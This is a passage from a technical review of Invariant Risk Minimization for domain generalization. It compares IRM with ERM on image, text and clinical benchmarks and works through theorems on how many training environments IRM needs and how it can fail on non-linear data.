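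IRM's error was lower than the baseline's on every test well: 0.120 against 0.136, 0.080 against 0.086, and 0.100 against 0.107. The average reduction was about 8%, compared with about 10% for a rival method that trains features not to carry information about which well they came from. The share of severe episodes detected rose from 20% to 60% with domain generalization, which matters more to a drilling crew than the average error. These figures are averages over five runs, without a measure of spread. The models also differ in more than their training objective, since the IRM model uses a small additional network to turn features into a prediction, while the baseline uses a single output unit. Yahia and colleagues did not report results for the larger model without the IRM penalty, so some of the 8% may come from its size.

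Results in object recognition are mixed. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, tested both methods on artificial datasets with misleading features. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Spawrious consists of AI-generated pictures of dogs, with each breed tied to certain backgrounds during training. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with accuracy on the worst combination of class and misleading feature in brackets.

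| Dataset | What changes at test | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour's link to the label reverses | 33.0 (25.1) | 65.1 (64.6) |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds become balanced | 62.9 (23.7) | 89.2 (84.4) |
| Spawrious, easy | One background per breed, then new pairings | 91.0 (84.1) | 93.0 (86.2) |
| Spawrious, hard | Two backgrounds per breed, then new pairings | 77.4 (54.9) | 64.7 (35.2) |

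The large Waterbirds gain may come from sampling, because ERM drew its training examples at random while IRM drew equally from each environment. When Medina and colleagues switched one version of their own method from random to group-balanced sampling, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds validation data rose from 18% to 86%. All five methods that used IRM's sampling, including IRM, averaged between 89% and 91% on Waterbirds, whatever their penalty. Sampling cannot explain the hard Spawrious result, because the other four methods scored 74% to 77% there with the same sampling. IRM's loss of more than ten points seems to come from IRM itself.

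The best evidence for IRM comes from text classification. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares ERM and IRM by using each to train a single linear layer on top of the same fixed language model, DistilBERT. The tasks were to judge whether book reviews are helpful, sort news by topic and tell thrillers from romances. Each task had two training environments where a shortcut worked to different degrees, and a test environment where it reversed. In one set-up, the researchers inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and never at test.

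They created shortcuts in three ways, because a feature can go along with a label for different reasons. The label may produce the feature, a hidden cause may produce both, or the data may over-represent examples where the two agree. Test accuracies in percent, with ERM first, were:

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
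| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Biased selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM won all nine comparisons, by 7 to 58 points. On data like the training data, it lost all nine by 2 to 12 points, as expected. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the two training environments and disappeared when they were identical.

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested IRM on a correlation that already existed in their data, between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% at test. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 43% for ERM. It helped most with similar professions, such as professor and psychologist, where the text contains fewer other clues. For attorneys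 and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

IRM had more difficulty with a shortcut that carries some meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. With λ = 10, IRM scored 74.5% at test against ERM's 73.9%. With λ = 100, it relied much less on the names: its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points when they appeared in reviews of the opposite sentiment, compared with 18.5 for ERM. But its overall score dropped to 70.4%. Choosing λ again means deciding in advance how much misleading evidence to expect.

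### Do the benchmarks test invariance?

Defenders of IRM can reply that most of these benchmarks don't test for the problem it was built to solve. If a dataset's environmental features never become harmful, IRM gives up accuracy without any benefit. Models that are more accurate in the training environments are then also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line", so the best strategy is to be as accurate as possible on the training data, as ERM is designed to be.

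Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conceded much of this in 2020. They wrote that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the pictures but probably not the relation between a picture and its label. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog. They also doubted whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when collecting some labelled cartoons would be easier. Sener and Koltun also rely on the relation between picture and label staying the same. Their method assumes that a single model can do well in both the training and test environments.

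DomainBed's scores allow a rough check of this reply. If training accuracy were a bad guide to new environments, switching from training-domain validation to the oracle should raise scores a lot. On the reversed Colored MNIST environment, the switch adds 20 points for ERM and 55 for IRM. On VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, it changes ERM's score by at most 1.4 points. Terra Incognita, where fixed cameras give each environment its own background, falls in between with a gain of 5.5 points. So the reply holds for most of DomainBed, but less well for Terra Incognita, where features that mislead at new sites seem to matter and IRM still trails ERM by nearly two points under the oracle.

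Other researchers have criticised the datasets on related grounds. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how much the environments within standard benchmarks differ and found them poorly separated. CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because it has seen similar or identical pictures. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* cites work on NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images. That work measured changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and labels. By those measures, earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

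Better datasets might not vindicate IRM, though, because it often fails to benefit from reversals. The clinical study included the reversals requested in the reply. IRM gained a little when the copied outcome reversed, but it had no consistent gain when the noise in patients' weight reversed and none when the link with gender reversed. On the hard version of Spawrious, where the backgrounds are designed to mislead, IRM was the worst of the established methods.

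The reply also faces a practical objection. WILDS collects shifts that occur in practice, and if misleading features seldom reverse in them, a method that helps only under reversal has few uses. A hospital might still want protection against a rare but disastrous reversal, but it would have to accept lower accuracy in ordinary conditions, and the clinical results give it little reason to think that the method would provide that protection.

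The source of the environments may matter as much as how the test data differ from the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. IRM's large wins in text classification also come from environments built around a shortcut that researchers had already identified. Patching a suspected flaw in an agent's task creates this kind of environment. But people who know the shortcut can often remove it, as Arjovsky and colleagues did by training a model with ERM on greyscale digits.

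## October 2020: how many environments linear data require

Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gave a sufficient number of environments for linear regression, but left open what IRM learns from fewer. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) answered that question for classification. In their model, IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features. Otherwise, its best solution relies on the environmental features, which it should drop.

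### The data model

Each example arises in four steps:

1. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
2. The invariant features, d_c numbers in all, come from a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c². Both values are the same in every environment.
3. The environmental features, d_e numbers in all, come from a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e². Both values can change from one environment to the next.
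4. A fixed function mixes the two groups into the input x without losing information. In the results below, this function is linear.

The learner has unlimited data from each environment and knows which environment each example came from. These generous assumptions separate the effect of having few environments from that of having few examples.

Suppose the two labels are equally common, and a feature has mean m when y = 1, mean −m when y = −1, and variance s² in both cases. The best classifier then sets the log-odds of y = 1 to 2m/s² times the feature. The optimal invariant predictor applies this formula to the invariant features alone. IRM accepts any feature whose ratio m/s² is the same in all training environments. A single environmental feature usually won't meet this condition, but the representation can also combine several environmental features into one, and the right combination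 may meet it.

### The threshold

Theorem 5.1 of the paper compares the number of training environments, E, with the number of environmental features, d_e.

- If E > d_e, then under technical conditions on the means and variances, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features, unless its classifier is zero. IRM then recovers the optimal invariant predictor.
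- If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some linear representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features, and has lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor. This holds for both the logistic loss and the error rate.

A blend of environmental features has d_e weights, and each environment imposes one equation on them. With d_e or fewer environments, some non-zero blend satisfies every equation. Adding that blend to the invariant features gives the classifier more information about the label, which lowers the training risk, so IRM selects this classifier over the one that uses only invariant features.

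For ten invariant and ten environmental features, Theorem 9 requires 12 environments and Theorem 5.1 requires 11. The difference is much larger for images, because the requirement in Theorem 9 depends on the number of inputs, such as pixels, while the one in Theorem 5.1 depends only on the number of environmental features behind them. The second half of Theorem 5.1 is the more important advance, because it shows that fewer environments are not enough in this model.

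Colored MNIST meets the requirement, at least by analogy, since it has one environmental feature (colour) and two training environments. The photographic datasets in DomainBed have at most five training environments, and backgrounds, lighting and camera angles can surely vary in more than five ways.

One might still hope that IRM would let in only a trace of the environmental features. Theorem 5.3 shows that it can do much worse. Under the same conditions as the second half of Theorem 5.1, there is a direction p of length 1 in the space of environmental features with

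p·μ_e = σ_e² μ̃ in every training environment,

where μ̃ is a single number. A classifier that uses this direction and ignores the invariant features satisfies IRM's constraint. It has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

σ_e μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c,

provided that the labels are not too unbalanced. Each side of the inequality is a signal strength, measured as the number of standard deviations between a class mean and the midpoint of the two classes.

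Rosenfeld and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often the inequality holds. When the environmental variances were 1, the left side stayed close to √(d_e − E) and the right side was typically √d_c. The environmental classifier therefore kept its advantage until E reached about d_e − d_c. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that would be about 90 environments.

### A worked example

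Suppose the data have one invariant feature with mean 1 and two environmental features, with equally common labels and variances of 1 throughout. The environmental means are (3, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 3) in the second. Each environmental feature fails IRM's check on its own because its mean changes between environments. Their sum passes because, along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the mean is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and the variance is 1 in both environments, so the same classifier is optimal in both.

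Now suppose that the environmental means change to (−3, −1) at test time, which reverses the correlation found in the first environment.

| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error at test |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Both | 0.1% | 99.0% |

In this example, IRM and ERM learn exactly the same predictor, the one in the last row. It is IRM's best solution. It is also ERM's best linear solution because the two environments mirror each other, so equal weights on the two environmental features fit the pooled data best.

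Stricter versions of the invariance condition would not help here, because the blended feature has the same distribution for each label in both environments, and the classifier has the same risk in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that an alternative method, which penalizes differences in risk between environments, fails in the same way whenever the environmental variances are equal.

A picture of the constraint shows what a third environment adds. Let b₁ and b₂ be the weights on the two environmental features in the log-odds. A rule that uses only these features satisfies IRM's constraint in an environment with mean μ_e when

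b₁² + b₂² = 2(b₁μ_e1 + b₂μ_e2),

where μ_e1 and μ_e2 are the two components of μ_e. This equation describes a circle centred on μ_e that passes through the origin. The circles centred on (3, 1) and (1, 3) cross at the origin, where the rule ignores both features, and again at (4, 4), which is the misleading rule from the table. A third training environment with mean (2, −1) adds a circle that misses (4, 4). The three circles share only the origin. Allowing the invariant feature into the rule changes the radii, but the only solution that works in all three environments still has b₁ = b₂ = 0.

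The environmental features still predict well after the third environment is added. A rule that weights them 2 to 1 has error rates of 0.1%, 1.3% and 9.0% in the three environments, all well below the invariant feature's 15.9%. IRM excludes this rule because its best scale differs between environments, and this lowers training accuracy considerably.

The exact threshold also depends on the variances. With equal variances, as here, d_e + 1 environments are enough if their means do not all lie on one line (or, in higher dimensions, one flat surface). With unequal variances, d_e + 1 can be too few. For example, suppose the invariant feature is unchanged and the only environmental feature has mean 3 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 4 and variance 2 in the second. The blend 4 × (invariant feature) + 2 × (environmental feature) then has mean 10 and variance 20 in the first environment,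 and mean 12 and variance 24 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is one half in both, so the blend satisfies IRM's constraint, even though there are two environments and only one environmental feature. Its error rates are 1.3% and 0.7%, so IRM also selects it over the optimal invariant predictor.

This does not contradict Theorem 5.1 as stated in the paper's appendix, which includes a condition on the variances. But a short calculation shows that exactly d_e + 1 environments can never satisfy that condition. With one more environment, the problem arises only by coincidence, so d_e + 2 is the safe number when variances differ.

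Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested their threshold by training IRM on artificial data with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the environmental ones 99.8%. Over five runs, IRM generally behaved like ERM with up to six environments, and failed badly when the environmental means reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. It occasionally found the invariant solution with only six, and the researchers suspect this is because the misleading solution is then a single point, like (4, 4) above, which the training procedure can miss. To get these results, they had to tune λ and the learning rate closely, because otherwise IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution.

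### Methods that need fewer environments

In a talk on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more than d_e environments seems unachievable in practice, and suggested that stronger assumptions might lower the requirement to about √d_e or even log d_e. Two later papers lowered the requirement by replacing IRM with other methods. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduced it to a logarithmic number of environments, and *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) reduced it to as few as two. The table shows what each method requires for 100 environmental features.

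| Method | Environments needed | Main extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 101, or 102 if variances differ | None beyond the data model |
| Subspace recovery from means | 101 | The number of environmental features is known |
| Subspace recovery from means, ten classes | 11 | Each class has its own environmental means |
| Subspace recovery from covariances | 2 | The environmental variance differs between them |
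| Iterative feature matching | Grows with log 100 | Environmental covariances contain random noise |

The methods of Wang and colleagues rely on the fact that only the environmental features differ between environments. The first method averages all the inputs with label +1 in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only in environmental directions. The method finds those directions with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary. It then removes those directions from the inputs and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left.

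In the worked example, the average features in the first two environments are (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3), with the invariant feature first. Their difference is (0, 2, −2), so the method removes that direction but keeps (1, 1)/√2, the same misleading blend of the other two features that IRM accepts. A third environment gives the method a second direction to remove, which leaves only the invariant feature. The method therefore needs about as many environments as IRM, but it needs no condition on the variances, and it replaces a training problem that has many local minima with steps a computer can solve exactly.

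If every class has its own environmental means, k classes reduce the requirement to d_e/k + 1 environments, rounded up, because each environment supplies more averages. Two classes don't reduce it in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the mean for one label is the negative of the mean for the other and so adds no information.

The second method compares covariances instead of averages. If the environmental variance is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other cancels the invariant features and leaves all the environmental ones. Two environments are then enough, however many environmental features there are. The method relies on the same difference in variance that caused IRM's error with the 4-and-2 blend. It doesn't work on the worked example, where all the variances are equal. With limited data, it is also unreliable when the variances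 are close, because sampling noise hides the difference.

Iterative feature matching assumes less about the covariances. They can take almost any form, even one that an adversary chooses, as long as each environment then adds its own random noise to them. The method divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round, keeping the largest set of directions whose covariances match across that group. Because the noise is independent, an environmental direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes roughly half or more of the remaining environmental directions, so 100 features take about seven rounds. Group size also grows slowly, by further logarithmic factors.

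Chen and colleagues prove that with these random covariances, a purely environmental feature still satisfies IRM's constraint when there are d_e environments or fewer. The proof uses the same idea as the two circles. Each environment contributes an ellipsoid through the origin, and a result from topology implies that these ellipsoids almost always meet at a second point.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about noise. Chen and colleagues mention that under the same assumption, an even simpler algorithm succeeds with a constant number of environments. They set that algorithm aside because it depends entirely on the details of the data model. Their own method requires the number of invariant features in advance, and the proof assumes unlimited data from each environment.

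Feature matching did better than ERM and IRM with the same number of environments, between 3 and 15, in tests on normally distributed data with 3 invariant and 32 environmental features. The full method does not carry over to images, because its matching stage ignores the labels and would not find features that predict them. Chen and colleagues instead matched features at several layers of a network while training it on the labels. On a version of MNIST with an added row of misleading noise, this worked better than matching only at the last layer.

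For images and text, Wang and colleagues first train a network in the usual way and then apply subspace recovery to its internal features. They report consistent accuracy gains on the groups with the lowest accuracy. The guarantees do not cover this use, because a network's features may not follow the linear model.

### When more environments do not help

In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, environmental features carry information about the label that the invariant features lack. This is often not true of images. A person labels a photograph "cow" by looking at the animal, so once the animal's shape is known, the grass adds no information about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRM can fail in such cases even with infinitely many environments.

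The paper's simplest example has two features that are each 0 or 1. The label equals the invariant feature, and the environmental feature usually agrees with it, at a rate that varies between environments. One possible rule adds half the environmental feature to the invariant feature and predicts 1 if the total exceeds 0.75. This rule is right for all four combinations of values, so it makes no errors in any of these environments, and IRM does not rule it out when risk is measured by the error rate. But if the environmental feature is −1 in a new environment, the total for an example with label 1 is only 0.5, and the rule wrongly predicts 0.

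The proposed remedy adds an information bottleneck, a preference for representations that carry as little information about the input as possible. Among invariant predictors with low enough risk, the combined method selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy. If the two features agree 90% of the time, the pair carries about 1.47 bits, while the invariant feature alone carries 1 bit and predicts just as well. In practice, the method minimizes the IRMv1 objective plus a penalty on the variance of the output.

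The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance condition in every case. If the label depends on two invariant features together, and a single environmental feature predicts it slightly better than they do, the environmental feature is both more accurate and more compact. The bottleneck therefore favours it, and only the invariance condition penalises it.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the combined method works when the invariant features determine the label, up to random flips at a fixed rate. The proof needs several assumptions. The most important is that every value of the invariant features in new environments also appeared in training. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because if the training values leave a gap between the two classes, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and no algorithm can determine which one is right for a new example in the gap.

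The bottleneck doesn't reduce the number of environments required in the other case, where environmental features carry extra information. There, the guarantee for the combined method covers linear regression and requires more than 2d environments for d inputs, the same number Ahuja and colleagues quote for IRM.

They tested the methods on small linear problems with three training environments each. The first row below shows squared error and the other two show error rates. The oracle is a model trained on data in which the researchers had shuffled the environmental features to make them useless.

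| Problem | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, environmental features carry extra information | 13.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Classification, invariant features determine the label | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification, environmental features carry extra information | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 1% |

The second row shows a very good result, but the bottleneck achieves it without IRM. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the bottleneck did better without the IRM penalty than with it. In the last row, where IRM should have an advantage, three environments were too few for any of the methods.

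### How many domains suffice in general

The results so far concern particular methods and mostly linear data. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many environments, or domains, any learner needs. An unknown process draws domains at random, and the learner sees n of them. It must find a classifier with an error of at most τ, say 30%, in all but a small fraction of future draws. Dwork and colleagues assume almost nothing about how the domains are related, only that some classifier in the chosen class has an error of at most τ − α in every domain, for some margin α.

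The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, D, which is the size of the largest set of domains that a class of classifiers can shatter. The class shatters a set if, for every way of splitting the set in two, it contains a classifier with error below τ − α on all domains in the first part and above τ on all domains in the second. Success on some domains in a shattered set therefore doesn't predict success on the others.

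Their method picks the classifier whose largest error over the training domains is smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of new domains where it exceeds τ is at most of order

(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general, although the proof sometimes has to add a few domains to the original family. ERM can fail in this setting. Suppose one classifier has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has 0% in half the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 25%, even though it is no better than guessing in half the domains.

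D is usually hard to compute, but Dwork and colleagues show that it is at most of order V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, V grows in proportion to the dimension of the data, so this general bound is again roughly linear in that dimension. The bound can be far above the true value, because D is 1 when the domains are similar enough.

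This guarantee is weaker than the one IRM is meant to provide, because it covers most draws from the same process and not the worst possible environment. In the worked example, the two training environments can't be used to tell which of these goals is appropriate. If future means resemble (3, 1) and (1, 3), the rule based on (1, 1)/√2 is an excellent choice, and the method of Dwork and colleagues would rightly use it. But the guarantee doesn't apply if someone can set the means to (−3, −1), since the process that produced the training domains might never produce a domain with those means.

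All of these results assume that each domain supplies enough data. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a formula for the number of samples needed per domain. It adds a fixed minimum to a term that is inversely proportional to the number of domains, E. For a target error of 0.1 and Zheng's illustrative constants, each domain needs about 921/E + 50 samples, which is 971 for a single domain and 142 for each of ten.

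The floor is plausible, but the proof wrongly assumes that one rule fitted to the pooled data has an average training error no higher than that of separate rules fitted to each domain, when the reverse is true. If the same inputs have one label in half the domains and the opposite label in the other half, any single rule is wrong half the time on average, however much data each domain supplies. The formula therefore guarantees nothing when the best rule differs between domains, as it does whenever environmental features are informative.

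## October 2020: a non-linear predictor that only looks invariant

In the linear model, IRM works once it has enough environments. In the same paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that adding environments is unreliable as a fix when the data are non-linear. Their Theorem 6.1 describes a predictor that ignores the environmental features on almost all of the training data but uses them almost everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, however many training environments there are.

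### Building the predictor

The data model is the same as in the linear case, except that the function that mixes the features into the input can be any function that loses no information. The representation can also be any function, so it can undo the mixing and recover the invariant features z_c and the environmental features z_e. To keep the formulas short, we assume every environmental feature has variance 1, so environments differ only in their means μ_e.

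The construction relies on examples with many features lying at a predictable distance from their mean. In environment e, examples with label +1 scatter around μ_e. Each environmental feature is usually within a unit or two of its mean, but the deviations add up over d_e features, so an example's distance from μ_e is nearly always close to √d_e, or about 10 for 100 features. A ball around μ_e with a somewhat larger radius therefore contains almost all of these examples. Examples with label −1 scatter around −μ_e, so they require a second ball centered there.

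The predictor works as follows:

1. For every training environment, draw one ball around μ_e and another around −μ_e, each with radius √(ε·d_e). Here ε is any number greater than 1.
2. Recover z_c and z_e from the input.
3. If z_e lies inside any ball, replace it with zeros. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Apply one fixed linear classifier to the result. Its weights on z_c are those of the optimal invariant predictor, and its weights on z_e are the ones that minimize the average training loss.

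Inside the balls, the zeros cancel the weights on z_e, so the predictor is exactly the optimal invariant one. Outside them, it is the predictor ERM would choose.

### Why the training data barely reveal the difference

The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, the bound is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. The actual fraction is smaller, on the order of one in 100 million, so a training set of 100,000 examples would probably contain none on which the two predictors differ. In their talk on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues call the two "totally indistinguishable" unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d_e.

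The argument needs many environmental features. With ten of them and ε = 2, the bound is 29% and the actual fraction is about 3%, which is large enough to detect with a modest dataset. Larger balls would reduce that fraction, but the predictor would then behave well over a wider region.

The IRM penalty is even smaller than p, because only examples outside the balls contribute to the gradient, and the penalty squares that gradient. If every μ_e has length 10, the constants in the proof limit the penalty to about 0.00000003. Even multiplied by the λ of roughly 91,000 used for Colored MNIST, the penalty would add at most about 0.003 to the objective.

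A large enough λ would make the penalty matter, but on the rare examples outside the balls, the constructed predictor usually has a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor because it uses more information. This lowers IRM's objective by an amount proportional to p, while the penalty raises it by an amount proportional to λp². The constructed predictor can therefore score better on the objective unless λ is very large, roughly on the scale of 1/p.

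In the linear case, every additional environment ruled out some of the misleading solutions. Here it only adds two more balls.

### How far away a new environment must be

The predictor behaves like ERM in a new environment whose mean μ_new is far enough from all the balls. The theorem requires, for some δ > 0 and every training environment e,

‖μ_new − μ_e‖ ≥ (√ε + δ)√d_e and ‖μ_new + μ_e‖ ≥ (√ε + δ)√d_e.

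It then matches ERM on all but a fraction q of the new data, where

q = 2E · exp(−δ²) / (δ√π)

and E is the number of training environments. With ten environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005, so the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of the data. With 1,000 environments, q rises to about 5%, but increasing δ to 4 brings it down to 0.003%.

For d_e = 100, ε = 2 and δ = 3, the required distance is 44, which is much more than necessary. The proof overstates the spread of the new data along any single direction by a factor of √d_e. (It also uses a bound on the tail of the normal distribution that is too small, but the first error more than compensates for the second when there are at least two environmental features.)

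More worryingly, a direct calculation shows that a new environment doesn't have to be unusual for nearly all its examples to fall outside the balls. Suppose the means of all environments, old and new, are independent draws from one normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction. When d_e = 100, two such means are typically about 14 apart, and at that distance over 99% of the new examples already lie outside all 20 balls.

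### Reversing one training environment is not enough

The full version of the theorem, in the appendix, does not apply to a new environment that exactly reverses a training environment, so that μ_new = −μ₁. It puts a ball around −μ₁ as well as μ₁, so this new environment is at the centre of a ball and fails the distance condition. The informal version, given earlier in the paper, nevertheless predicts almost zero accuracy when the correlations are reversed.

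Reversal changes which label goes with which features, but not the features themselves. If the labels are equally common, the reversed environment has the same mix of environmental features as the original. The predictor ignores those features wherever the training data lie, so it ignores them in the reversed environment too.

An example shows how much this matters. Take ten training environments whose means have length 10 and are at right angles to one another, in 100 dimensions. Add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and let the labels be equally common. ERM's best weights on the environmental features are then 0.2 times the sum of the ten means. With ε = 2, the error rates are:

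| Mean of the environment | Distance to nearest ball centre | Optimal invariant predictor | ERM | Constructed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ (training) | 0 | 15.9% | 0.05% | 15.9% |
| −μ₁ | 0 | 15.9% | 99.7% | 15.9% |
| −(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃) | 14.1 | 15.9% | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |
| −5.5μ₁ | 45 | 15.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Only the last environment meets the theorem's distance condition for δ = 3, although the predictor already fails in the one above it. (Ten environments are also few enough for the linear failure, and here ERM's solution satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. The balls add something because one could draw them around 1,000 environments just as easily.)

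An error rate near 97.5% requires more than distance. The theorem adds three conditions:

- ERM's weights on the environmental features must be at least partly right in every training environment. Formally, their product with μ_e must be at least (1 − γ) · 2‖μ_e‖² for some γ below 1, where 2‖μ_e‖² is the value for that environment's own best weights.
- The new mean must be a reversed combination of the training means, μ_new = −Σ α_e μ_e. The proof needs the weights α_e to be non-negative.
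- The reversed signal must be strong enough to overwhelm the invariant features:

Σ α_e‖μ_e‖² ≥ (‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β₀|/2 + σ_ERM) / (1 − γ).

Here β₀ is the prior log-odds of the label, which is zero for balanced labels, and σ_ERM is the standard deviation of the ERM classifier's output. Under these conditions, the average output for either label is at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the error rate is above 97.5% minus q.

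In the example, γ is 0.9 and the right-hand side is about 76. Reversing the first environment makes the left-hand side 100, so the reversed environment meets all three conditions. Only the distance condition prevents the failure.

The −μ₁ row shows that ERM gets 99.7% of that environment's inputs wrong even though they look just like training inputs, while the constructed predictor does as well there as the optimal invariant predictor. This weakens the paper's broader claim that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues base that claim on IRM failing in distant environments and ERM already doing well in similar ones. Colored MNIST is a similar case, because every combination of digit and colour (red or green) in its test set also occurs in training, only at different rates, so Theorem 6.1 gives no reason to expect IRM to fail on it.

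### Other penalties miss it too

Most of the theorem does not depend on the IRM objective. Whatever penalty a researcher uses, the predictor agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and reverts to ERM far from that data. Only the claim that the penalty is small has to be proved again for each method.

For a penalty on the variance of risk between environments, the proof is short. The optimal invariant predictor has the same error rate in every environment, and the constructed predictor differs from it on at most a fraction p of the data. The constructed predictor's error rates can therefore vary by no more than p, so their variance is at most p²/4. In the example where p is 4 in a million, this variance is less than 1 in 100 billion. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect similar results for other penalties that compare averages over the training environments.

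### Does the existence of a bad solution matter?

The theorem proves only that a bad predictor exists. Gradient descent might never produce anything like it, because the constructed representation has to undo the mixing function, check the result against every ball and switch rules at the edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that limiting the representation's complexity might help in the non-linear case.

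But the theorem also supports a weaker conclusion that does not depend on balls. If almost no training examples lie in some region, the penalty barely constrains what a network does there. Its behaviour then depends on the architecture, the starting point and the training procedure. A network may still apply the invariant rule in new regions, but because of those factors rather than the penalty.

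Another objection is that the constructed predictor goes wrong only where new data barely overlap with the training data. The training environments can overlap completely with each other, since the construction works just as well if all their means are close together. The objection is strong for Colored MNIST, where training and test images overlap, and weaker for a new hospital whose scanner produces images unlike any in the training set.

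### Guarantees for non-linear data

Later work includes positive results for non-linear data, but only under assumptions that rule out the difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) studies the exact, two-level IRM problem with any continuous representation. It uses a stricter form of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of the label given the features to match across environments. Under the paper's conditions, every solution has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

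The crucial condition is that any representation invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all other environments. The training data must also cover every possible value of the invariant features, and the representation needs more dimensions than there are invariant features. A user can choose the number of dimensions, but not whether the crucial condition holds. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments would satisfy it in their general setting.

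Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, because the constructed predictor has a tiny but non-zero penalty and so violates the exact constraint. Training on a finite sample with a finite λ can enforce that constraint only approximately, and Toyota and Fukumizu explicitly set aside how to solve the exact problem.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the IRM objective with a method that has three stages:

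1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that explains each input through a small set of hidden variables. The network also receives the label and the environment of each training example.
2. Find the direct causes of the label among the hidden variables. Two causes of the same effect become more dependent on each other once the effect is known, so the method tests every pair for this pattern.
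3. Train a classifier on the causes alone. For an input from a new environment, search for the hidden variables that best explain it and pass the causes to the classifier.

Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the first stage recovers the true hidden variables, up to their order and a simple transformation of each. The complete method then generalizes to all permitted environments.

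The proof requires much more information than IRM does. The hidden variables, given the label and environment, must follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. The causal graph must have no unobserved common causes, and the process that turns hidden variables into inputs must be the same in every environment. The distribution of the hidden variables must also change in enough independent ways, which takes at least 2n + 1 combinations of label and environment for n hidden variables. With ten invariant and 100 environmental features, that is at least 221 combinations, or 111 environments if there are two labels. If the label takes many more values, one environment can be enough.

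The data model of Rosenfeld and colleagues fails this requirement with any number of environments, because the requirement covers variances as well as means, and in their model the variance of the invariant features is the same in every environment. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to their model and doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1.

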